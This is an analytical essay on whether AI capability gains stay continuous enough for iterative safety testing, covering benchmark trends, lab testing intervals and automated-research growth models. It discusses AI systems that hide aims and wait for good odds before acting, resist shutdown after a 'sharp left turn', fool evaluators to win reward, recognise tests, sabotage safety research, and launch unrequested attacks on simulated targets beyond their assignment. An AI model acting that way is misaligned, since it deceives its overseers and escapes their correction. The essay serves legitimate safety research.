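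Researchers have not settled whether abilities emerge suddenly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the question as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and if someone can point to a mechanism inside the model.

The dispute about metrics is only partly relevant to a safety plan, though. A criminal who needs all 50 steps of an attack to work gets almost no help from a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, but a great deal from one that succeeds 99% of the time. Shah and colleagues admit that people often care about the abrupt measure of an ability and not "its linear cousin", and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict one from the other. They add that smooth metrics may partly reflect hindsight,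 since researchers look for them after seeing a jump.

A lab that tracks the smooth measure can still get some warning. If it saw accuracy per step rise from 0.90 to 0.93 to 0.96, it would have good reason to expect trouble soon. But the forecast would need to be very precise, because an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 per step raises success on the whole task by 24 percentage points. The forecast would also be wrong if models learned to notice and repair their own mistakes, because it assumes that every step must succeed the first time.

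Another gap in the evidence is elicitation, the techniques that bring out what a model can do. Most academic studies change only a model's size and hold the software around it fixed, whereas labs improve both at once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that including the software improvements might reveal larger jumps, and that methods applied after training can raise capability with fairly little computation.

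### Arguments for jumps still to come

Future AI might not follow the pattern of past progress. The argument for this that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that a model might gain many abilities at once when it crosses a threshold, perhaps when it can keep its reasoning coherent for long enough. As a small precedent, Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help until models reached about 10²³ training operations. Shah and colleagues point out that this is only the scale at which writing out the reasoning starts to beat answering directly, and that average performance with written reasoning rises smoothly.

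Grace's history shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, all those gains in speed entered the record at once, and it improved about fourfold. An AI system might similarly get better at each part of an attack for years but be no use to an attacker until it could complete a whole attack unaided.

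Such a jump need not be a surprise. Grace thinks someone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the leap in how fast weapons could cross the Atlantic, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to fly that far. A lab could make similar predictions if it knew which thresholds mattered. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) casts doubt on this, arguing that early warning works only if a dangerous ability has weaker precursors, if evaluators can measure them, and if they appear well before the ability itself. A better way of eliciting a model's abilities could reveal the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

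Shah and colleagues answer the threshold argument mostly by returning to history, arguing that jumps are rare in other fields even though those fields have thresholds too. Much of the support for the fourth claim therefore comes from the first, so it has the same weaknesses, including the ten-year cut-off.

They also consider the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of ways AI progress could compound, including single insights and AI that improves itself, but expect none of these to cause a jump in capability relative to inputs.

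### The record up to autumn 2026

Two authors of Google DeepMind's plan have since helped to build a better measure of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose co-authors include Albanie and Shah, put models and tests on a single scale. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so no single one can show a long trend. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains the method with an analogy to chess ratings. Each model has one number for capability, and each test has one for difficulty and another for how quickly scores on it rise. In the usual S-shaped form,

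expected score = *σ*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where *σ* is a curve that runs from 0 to 1. Models can be compared even if they never took the same tests, so long as other models link them. The method does not assume that capability rises steadily with time or computation, which makes it suitable for testing whether it does.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently covers 264 models and 59 tests (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*; *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update gives 14 points a year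 since September 2024.

The line therefore bends once and is otherwise fairly steady. This is the best public evidence that general capability has not jumped, though an average over 59 tests can easily hide a large gain on one of them. The scale also depends on the choice of *σ*, because a different curve would stretch some parts of it and compress others.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses a more concrete measure. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. (A correction in March cut the values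 for recent models by up to 20%.)

Doubling every 89 days from Opus 4.5's horizon gives about 14 hours after four months. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours. That is close to the trend, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so a much larger gain would have been hard to recognise. The change of pace around 2024 also shows that forecasts can be badly wrong even when no single model jumps. Over one year, doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17, so a forecaster who trusted the longer record would have been wrong by a factor of nearly five.

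Scores on the ARC-AGI tests come closest to a dramatic jump. The tests' designers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to work out the rules. People can solve every environment. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

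On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model works from. The 37-point gain required no new model, so it is a striking example of the elicitation problem that Shah and colleagues left open.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that results on the institute's cyber tasks have run ahead of the trend since 2024. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, successfully attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,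 did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the figures reflect the models' inclinations as well as their capabilities.

Judged by the limits that Google DeepMind's plan sets on the size and generality of a surprise, the four records come out differently:

| Record | Was any gain too large? | Was it too general? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No leap in the best score | No broad jump, and this is the record best suited to finding one |
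| METR's time horizons | Close to trend until the tasks became too short | Unclear, since the tasks mostly involve software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Two steps of about 30 points each; from near zero to near perfect if the better harness counts | One kind of problem |
| UK cyber tests | A rise of 23 points on one attack, well short of reliable | One field, though a dangerous one |

None of them tests the limit on how often surprises occur. A surprise is a departure from a forecast, and labs seldom publish forecasts for their models before training them. An outsider looking back over 2026 can count the steep rises but can't tell how many of them surprised the labs.

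### Why the calendar is a poor substitute for inputs

All four records track progress over time, not relative to inputs, and the labs do not publish how much computation they used to train the leading closed models of 2026. Even for GPT-4, Shah and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates. Ruan and colleagues could calculate training computation for open models as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They lacked those two numbers for closed models such as GPT-4, so they could place these models on their capability scale but could not calculate how much computation was used to train them.

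The bend in Epoch AI's index shows how much this matters. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these amount to 3.5 doublings of effective compute a year, or about elevenfold growth. Before April 2024, the index was rising by roughly 8 points a year, so if those rates held then, each doubling brought about 2.3 points.

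Afterwards the index rose by about 15 points a year, and there are two simple explanations. Effective compute may have kept growing elevenfold a year, in which case each doubling now added 4.3 points, nearly twice as much as before. Or each doubling may still have added 2.3 points while effective compute grew about a hundredfold a year. The second explanation is fully consistent with continuity, and the first is somewhat harder to reconcile with it. The published index would look the same in both cases, and the truth may well be a mixture of the two.

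More disclosure about computation would only partly help, because research effort is also an input and AI systems now supply some of it. A lab could settle much of this internally, since it knows its own computation and could commit to its predictions in advance, as Ruan and colleagues did. The public can currently conclude only that no leap in general capability has shown up over time. That is also mildly reassuring about whether capability has jumped relative to inputs, since a large jump of that kind would probably have shown up in the trend unless the growth of inputs slowed at the same time.

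### ARC-AGI and the deferral of goal drift

The ARC-AGI scores also bear directly on goal drift, the deferred risk that a system's goals change as it learns in use. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking models were too weak at such learning. Reasoning during use seemed much less powerful than drift would require. A 2020 analysis had predicted that AI would lag far behind people at learning to learn, and ARC-AGI tested the same skill with puzzles that AI did poorly on. Finally, developers use architectures that are less able to reason in long sequences because they can train them quickly.

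Within a year, the original ARC-AGI puzzles were no longer hard. The ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98% on them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a preview version of the same model scored just 0.37% in the first ARC-AGI-3 results, in March 2026. It could not yet explore an unfamiliar environment and learn its rules. By September, other companies' models could do much of this.

These scores don't show that any system's goals have drifted. The aim of an ARC-AGI puzzle stays the same, and a system can learn the puzzle's rules without changing its goals outside it. The scores also don't refute the point about architectures, although they make it a less convincing reason to expect weak learning in use. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, in which case the scores would overstate how well the models learn something new.

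The scores remove one reason for waiting and weaken the forecast that AI would lag far behind people at learning to learn. The second harness adds to the concern because it suggests that a developer can greatly improve what a model learns in use after training has ended.

Suppose a lab had followed the advice of Shah and colleagues to monitor this ability, and had set its alarm at a score of 10% on ARC-AGI-3. The best score passed 10% between March and July and reached 63% in early September. The lab would have had between six weeks and about six months to build a working safeguard for a problem it had deferred.

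## Testing whether safety checks can keep pace

The iterative approach needs enough time between steps for a lab to test its latest system and fix any problems it finds. Continuity alone does not guarantee that time, because it doesn't limit how fast inputs rise. The labs addressed this most directly in their first safety frameworks, which specified how far a model could advance before it had to be tested again.

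### The original intervals and margins

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

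| Framework | Test after a rise in effective compute of | Other trigger | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6x |

Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so a technique that cut the computation needed for the same result to a quarter would have required Anthropic to run a test, even with no additional processors. The three-month rule covered improvements that this measure might miss, such as better fine-tuning and better tools.

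Labs need a margin because they can easily overshoot a threshold. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time and may require fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level it was worried about, and aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would trigger its tests at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before reaching a critical level. OpenAI didn't specify the size of its margin and relied on forecasts, so its rules applied once it expected a model to reach a threshold.

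### How long a step lasts

Effective compute grows through both computation and better algorithms, so its yearly growth *G* is the product of the two. If *G* stays constant, an increase by a factor of *k* takes

months = 12 · ln *k* / ln *G*

With computation growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, *G* is 15, and a 4x step takes about six months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the step takes about five.

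| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2x step | 4x step | 6x step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 3.4 months | 6.9 months | 8.9 months |
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 100-fold | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |

The 11-fold row comes from the older estimates that Shah and colleagues cite. The 100-fold row shows roughly how much inputs would have to grow for that growth alone to explain the faster rise in Epoch AI's capability index since 2024.

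Anthropic's three-month rule was stricter than its 4x rule at all of these speeds. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year (4⁴) for a 4x increase to take only three months. In practice, elapsed time therefore mostly determined when tests were due, even though the labs presented effective compute as the main measure. OpenAI's 2x rule required tests about as often as a three-month rule would have.

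The margin has to cover the time that testing takes as well as the interval between tests. In the worst case, a model just fails to set off the alarm in one round of tests and is four times further on by the next. If training continues for *T* years while the lab works on the results, the margin *b* is wide enough only if

*k* · *G*ᵀ ≤ *b*

For Anthropic, that leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). At 15-fold annual growth, a lab uses this up in about eight weeks, and at 100-fold in less than five. Google DeepMind guaranteed only that the margin would be as wide as the interval, which in the worst case leaves no time.

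Eight weeks may be enough to finish a set of tests, but it is rarely enough to build a new safeguard and show that it works. If both together take three months, a lab that tests every 4x needs a margin of nearly 8x at 15-fold annual growth and nearly 13x at 100-fold. Anthropic could manage with 6x because it needed the margin only to notice a problem in time, and was counting on fixing it during the training pause it had promised if its safeguards were not ready.

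These calculations assume that tests reveal what a model can do. If someone finds a prompting technique worth a threefold increase in effective compute, a 6x margin shrinks to 2x, which is narrower than the interval at either company. OpenAI's 2023 framework includes a fictional case of this kind, in which a much better prompting technique leads the safety team to forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months.

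Automated research would shorten the steps further. Google DeepMind listed AI that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress as a critical capability, one of its warning levels. Algorithms that now improve threefold a year would then improve 27-fold (3³). With computation growing fivefold a year, each 6x step in the company's original schedule would take 4.4 months instead of 7.9.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

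Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer sets a fixed interval for testing. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. For later versions, it checks whether capability has materially increased and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may also test more often or move its alarm thresholds if progress suggests that the safety margin has become too narrow.

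Google DeepMind does not explain the change where it sets out the new procedure. One likely reason is that effective compute is a poor measure of gains from post-training and better software, which now account for much of AI progress. A lab that releases many versions of the same model also has good reason to ask which ones differ enough to matter. With a fixed interval, it would have to run full tests on a model that had barely changed, and might miss one that had improved in ways the interval did not measure.

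The disadvantage of the 2026 rule is that outsiders can't tell whether a test is overdue without knowing what the company considers a material change and whether it still considers its margin adequate. Under the 2024 rule, they needed only a good estimate of effective compute.

A full assessment tied to a model's first release may also come too late for automated research, because a lab can use the model to speed up its own work for months before releasing it. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by assessing risks at various points during development, checking for material changes after post-training, and applying separate conditions to high-risk internal use once a model reaches the critical level for machine learning research. To judge whether a model has reached that level, it may use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, since it does not expect any outside group to put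 much more effort into such research than it does.

The other two labs have also rewritten their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, only six weeks after version 3.3. It is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, and includes rules on when Anthropic must produce them. OpenAI explains in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations.

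That remark helps explain why testing may take longer from now on. A lab with a weak model only has to show that the model can't do something dangerous. Once the model can, the lab has to show that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers, which takes more work. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that go beyond its early-warning tests to include a systematic search for risks and an explicit decision about which are acceptable. Faster tests help, but OpenAI also wants to make sure that its scalable evaluations "are measuring the right things" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), which also takes time.

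Frameworks also change almost as quickly as models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. A 6x step takes about as long at the growth rates that seemed likely in 2024, so the company has usually had time for only about one step before replacing each version.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz approved of much of the early approach but thought its biggest danger was failing to anticipate what was coming "in exactly the most dangerous situations where something discontinuous happens". He also worried that a company could satisfy each requirement on paper while ignoring its purpose. The newer rules leave more to judgement, which makes them harder to satisfy mechanically but easier to interpret generously when a launch depends on the result.

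### Why automated research need not count as a jump

Automated AI research is the most obvious way for progress to outrun testing, and the labs have openly acknowledged this danger. In 2023, OpenAI put fully autonomous AI research at its critical level because it could set off an intelligence explosion, with capability gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

Shah and colleagues similarly think that if AI reaches expert level at machine learning research, there is a significant chance of a large jump in capabilities relative to calendar time. But they argue that the continuity assumption would still hold, because it is about progress relative to inputs, which include research effort by either people or machines.

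They apply the same reasoning to safety. If AI systems do much of the safety work, a sudden advance would look less sudden when measured by how much thought went into preparing for it. Suppose ten researchers need a year to prepare for the next model, or 120 person-months of work. AI systems that do the work of 400 researchers could do the same work in nine days. On this view, a three-week gap between models could allow as much preparation as a year does now.

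The argument is consistent, but it relies on the assumption that adding researchers shortens the work proportionally. Four hundred researchers may not be able to do in nine days what ten can do in a year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others and some decisions need the same few people. Whether safety checks can keep pace therefore depends on how fast research accelerates and how much of the safety work can accelerate with it.

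### A growth model for automated research

Shah and colleagues base their case for acceleration on a standard model of economic growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. The proportional growth rate of *A* is

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(−*β*) · *I*^*λ*

Here *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how well extra effort turns into progress, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent *β* describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

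Suppose AI takes over all of the research and runs on a fixed stock of computation *c*. More efficient software then does proportionally more research, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

If *γ* is 1, software improves exponentially and every doubling takes equally long. If *γ* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is faster than exponential.

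The condition *γ* > 1 is the same as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles in the long run. If *r* is 0.8, a doubling of effort produces 0.8 doublings of efficiency, which feed back as 0.8 doublings of effort and produce 0.64 more doublings of efficiency, so the rounds keep shrinking. If *r* is 1.2, each round is larger than the last.

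To see how fast this could go, take *γ* = 1.2, start *A* at 1, and set the combined constant *θc*^*λ*, the rate constant, to 1 per year. For *γ* above 1 the solution is

*A*(*t*) = [1 − (*γ* − 1)*t*]^(−1/(*γ* − 1))

The first doubling takes (1 − 2^(−0.2)) / 0.2 = 0.65 years, or about eight months. Each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before it, so the eighth takes just under three months.

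| *γ* | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Eighth doubling | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.9 months | 13.5 months | 23.5 months | 10.2 years |
| 1.0 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 5.5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 5.1 months | 2.9 months | 3.4 years |

For *γ* = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after five years. This is impossible, so the model must break down before then, but it could still be accurate for the first several doublings. A small change in *γ* makes little difference in the first few months, so a lab would find it very hard to tell then whether it was in the top row or the bottom one.

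The best measurements do not settle the question. Shah and colleagues report estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), who had the most data for computer chess and found *r* = 0.83 there, with a standard error of 0.15. The central estimate is below 1, so chess research alone would not produce runaway progress, but the gap is only a little more than one standard error. If the error is roughly normal, the 95% range is about 0.54 to 1.12, and the chance that the true value is above 1 is about 13%. In four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

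Shah and colleagues point out two simplifications in the model that have opposite effects. It assumes that thought alone drives progress, which overstates growth because researchers also need computation for experiments. It also holds the stock of computation fixed, which understates growth because labs keep buying more. Evidence from chess programs may not apply to frontier models, because a chess programmer can test an idea far more cheaply than a lab can train a large model.

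Experts are just as divided. Shah and colleagues cite economists such as William Nordhaus, who thinks economic growth of 20% a year is at least a century away, and Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think AI is more than 50% likely to bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

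### Could anything count against continuity?

A weakness of the continuity assumption is that an intelligence explosion like the one in the growth model could fully satisfy it. Research effort doubles whenever *A* does, so if each doubling adds ten points of capability, progress stays steady relative to inputs, even in the last days before efficiency becomes infinite.

Shah and colleagues count drastic acceleration as a jump in a footnote, but that does not help here. The footnote would apply if successive doublings of effort brought gains of 10, 20 and then 40 points, but not if each doubling brought 10 points and the doublings came a day apart.

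Continuity then means that a lab could in principle test a model at every small step, but it might not have time to.

The way labs measure effective compute makes the assumption even harder to test, because they calculate it partly from model performance. Anthropic tracked it through measures such as how well a model predicts text, and Google DeepMind called it a measure of performance. If a model turned out unexpectedly capable, its effective compute would also be unexpectedly high, and its capability would appear to be on trend. Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to test, because surprising progress brings the next test forward, but it can't show whether capability has jumped.

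Automated research has the same problem, since a lab could explain away a surprise by raising its estimate of how much research its AI agents had done. To rule this out, the lab has to measure the agents' productivity separately.

For example, a lab might expect research effort to rise 2.3-fold and raise capability by 12 points, with computation unchanged. Suppose the next model gained 30 points, which would normally require an eightfold rise in effort. The lab could keep the continuity assumption only if it believed its agents had done about 3.5 times as much useful research as it had estimated. It could check this by giving similar projects to teams with and without agents. If the agents were about as productive as first estimated, the extra 18 points would count against continuity.

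A lab could run this test now. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would forecast each model's capabilities internally before training, and Google DeepMind already treats its own research progress as evidence. Outsiders don't see the forecasts or the productivity figures, so they would have almost no way to show that the assumption is false once AI does a large part of the research.

### Does safety work speed up equally?

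Shah and colleagues make a reasonable argument that safety research will keep pace with capabilities research, at least at first. They expect near-term AI to speed up tasks such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and building reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Both kinds of research use these tasks, so both should accelerate at roughly similar rates.

For the longer term, they admit that it is "hard to predict" whether self-improvement will favour capability research or safety research. If it heavily favours capability, they think labs may need to invest more in applying AI to safety. They leave the method to future work because it will depend on what the AI systems are good at.

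If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested, it will probably help capability research more than safety research. Capability researchers can often have agents try hundreds of changes to a training method and keep whichever raises a score. Safety researchers have fewer scores they can trust, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test.

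The growth model shows how much it matters if part of the safety work cannot accelerate. If *γ* is again 1.2 and a safety team needs three months to test and correct the system after each doubling, the work fits comfortably into the first doubling but not into the eighth, which begins about three years after the start. Labour is hardly scarce by then, since the lab has 128 times as much automated research labour as it had at first.

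Now suppose AI can do half of the safety work instantly. The other half still takes a month and a half, because people have to make decisions and wait for experiments that can't be sped up. The work then fits until the thirteenth doubling, five later than before, but those doublings happen so quickly that the lab gains only eleven months. To gain much more time, it would have to shorten the part that depends on people or slow down the research.

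Shah and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They expect that AI will eventually do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires, at a time when people have to make decisions quickly by human standards. They therefore want people to be able to verify the results of automated safety research efficiently. A lab that trusted those results without checking them would save time, but it would no longer be testing its systems as the iterative approach requires.

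The acceleration also depends on alignment. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence: training an aligned model, and containing the damage if the model is misaligned. They point out that only an aligned model can be relied on to do its best at aligning the next one. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it would be much less effective against subtle sabotage of safety research, because that research is hard to verify. A lab that was unsure whether its model was aligned could therefore use it more safely to speed up capability research than safety research, because bad capability work shows up in the scores.

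### How far automation had gone by autumn 2026

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but only a very large measurement error could explain the whole rise.

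If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a lab can hand over much of its work and still be limited by the speed of the rest.

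OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, published by Help Net Security in September 2026, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

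Independent evidence suggests that judgement is currently more of a bottleneck than labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, an agent that can run experiments but cannot tell whether the answer is good would leave safety researchers with most of the work that is hardest to speed up.

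If an agent did as much research in a day as a person, OpenAI's count of agent-workdays would imply a total research effort about four times that of its staff alone. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024. Agents may get much less done in a day than people do, progress may be limited by the computing power available for experiments, or the effects may not yet have reached released models. If the effects are only delayed, the acceleration will appear in the index months after it began inside the labs.

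In the meantime, the effect on test schedules is modest. With computation growing fivefold a year and algorithms threefold, a 4x step takes 6.1 months. If algorithmic progress were 1.35 times as fast, it would take 5.4 months. At twice the speed, an acceleration Anthropic had not seen, it would take 4.4 months. That is still longer than the three months between tests that Anthropic promised in 2023, but considerably less time than it may need to build a safeguard for whatever the tests reveal.

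## Testing whether alignment carries over to stronger models

Extra time between models helps a lab only if what it learns from one model applies to the next. The iterative approach assumes that faults in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones, and that a fix for one model will also work on its successor. Labs can't test these assumptions with capability scores, because a model's behavior depends on its aims and opportunities as well as its abilities.

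### How behaviour can change suddenly

Suppose a system has a hidden aim that its developers would reject, and acts on it only when success is more likely than not. Each new model is slightly more capable than the last, so the chance of success rises steadily across models from 0.40 to 0.60.

| Model | Average chance of success | Acts, if all opportunities are alike | Acts, if opportunities vary |
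|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Never | 2% of the time |
| B | 0.44 | Never | 12% |
| C | 0.48 | Never | 34% |
| D | 0.52 | Always | 66% |
| E | 0.56 | Always | 88% |
| F | 0.60 | Always | 98% |

If all opportunities are alike, the lab sees three well-behaved models in a row, then a fourth that misbehaves whenever it can. In the last column, the chance of success varies between opportunities with a standard deviation of 0.05, so behaviour changes gradually enough to give some warning. A lab that watched model A through 100 independent opportunities would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

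The tipping point need not be one half. Let *G* be what the system gains by succeeding and *L* what it loses by failing, both compared with continuing to behave well. With a chance of success *p*, it acts if *p* · *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose from a failed attempt. If it would lose only a ninth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it acts whenever its chance of success is above 0.1, and the lab will probably see failed attempts before a successful one. If a system would instead lose nine times as much as it would gain, perhaps because exposure would also ruin the prospects of later models with the same aim, it waits until its chance of success is above 0.9, so its first attempt will probably succeed.

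These figures also assume that the system can't tell a test from a real opportunity, which may not be true of stronger models.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI describes an imaginary lab that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions, to let operators remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly, and the lab concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to do well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. It keeps its skills but loses its willingness to let people shut it down. Soares calls this a sharp left turn.

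He expects this because many kinds of training teach the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, which pushes capable systems towards general intelligence. Nothing comparable pushes their goals towards the ones their developers intended. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so greater capability works against the restrictions the lab trained into it.

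Much of Soares's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, and when people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. He also thinks the range of what animals can do increased sharply when humans arrived. For example, humans can fly faster than any other animal because they have machines.

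In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, from what is now Google DeepMind, split the argument into three claims. The claims are that capabilities generalise to many new domains, that alignment methods that used to work fail during the transition, and that people can't intervene because they either don't notice or can't find better methods in time. In their version, the argument doesn't require all capabilities to generalise together or the change to be sudden.

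Continuity mainly contradicts the optional parts. A lab's systems could come to generalise far over five models instead of one, and their goals could still fail to generalise as far. The slower change would give people more chances to notice the problem, which makes the third claim less likely, but noticing helps only if they can then find a method that works or are willing to stop.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how steady progress could end in a sudden transition. A model might improve at many skills while one weak skill, such as understanding its own situation, holds it back. If a task needs four skills, and the model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 5% of the time, it completes the task in under 4% of attempts. Raising the fourth skill to 90% raises the completion rate to 66%. Shah and colleagues rely on bottlenecks like this to limit the effect of unexpected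 improvements in narrow areas, but such an improvement can have a large effect if it removes the last bottleneck.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replies to Yudkowsky, whose argument is similar to Soares's. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training AI, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he thinks animal breeding is a better one. He expects that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would have worked across the present range of human behaviour, though it might break down far beyond it. He also sees no reason for a lab to align a weak system and then rely on its good behaviour surviving one huge increase in intelligence, since the lab can keep training as capability rises. This argument depends on continuity, because a sudden jump in capability would leave the lab no intermediate systems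 to train.

Others have argued, against Soares, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI and how much it acts on its own. If that explanation is right, evidence from closely supervised chatbots may not settle what happens when agents work for weeks with little oversight.

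Soares's view is hard to test. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify those thresholds in advance.

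### Faults that training hides

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that iteration can fail for much more ordinary reasons. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he reasons that people will probably survive if developers can see problems and fix them, so research should concentrate on cases where they can't. He accepts that a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive system could make iteration fail, but argues that it can also fail without either.

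One of his examples is a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The developers stop reporting errors, and the product fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness, because it rewards whatever looks good to a person. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

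Testers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting a design that works perfectly but that anyone could turn into a bomb. Testers would not discover this unless they thought to check for it. Similarly, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people took decades to become clear.

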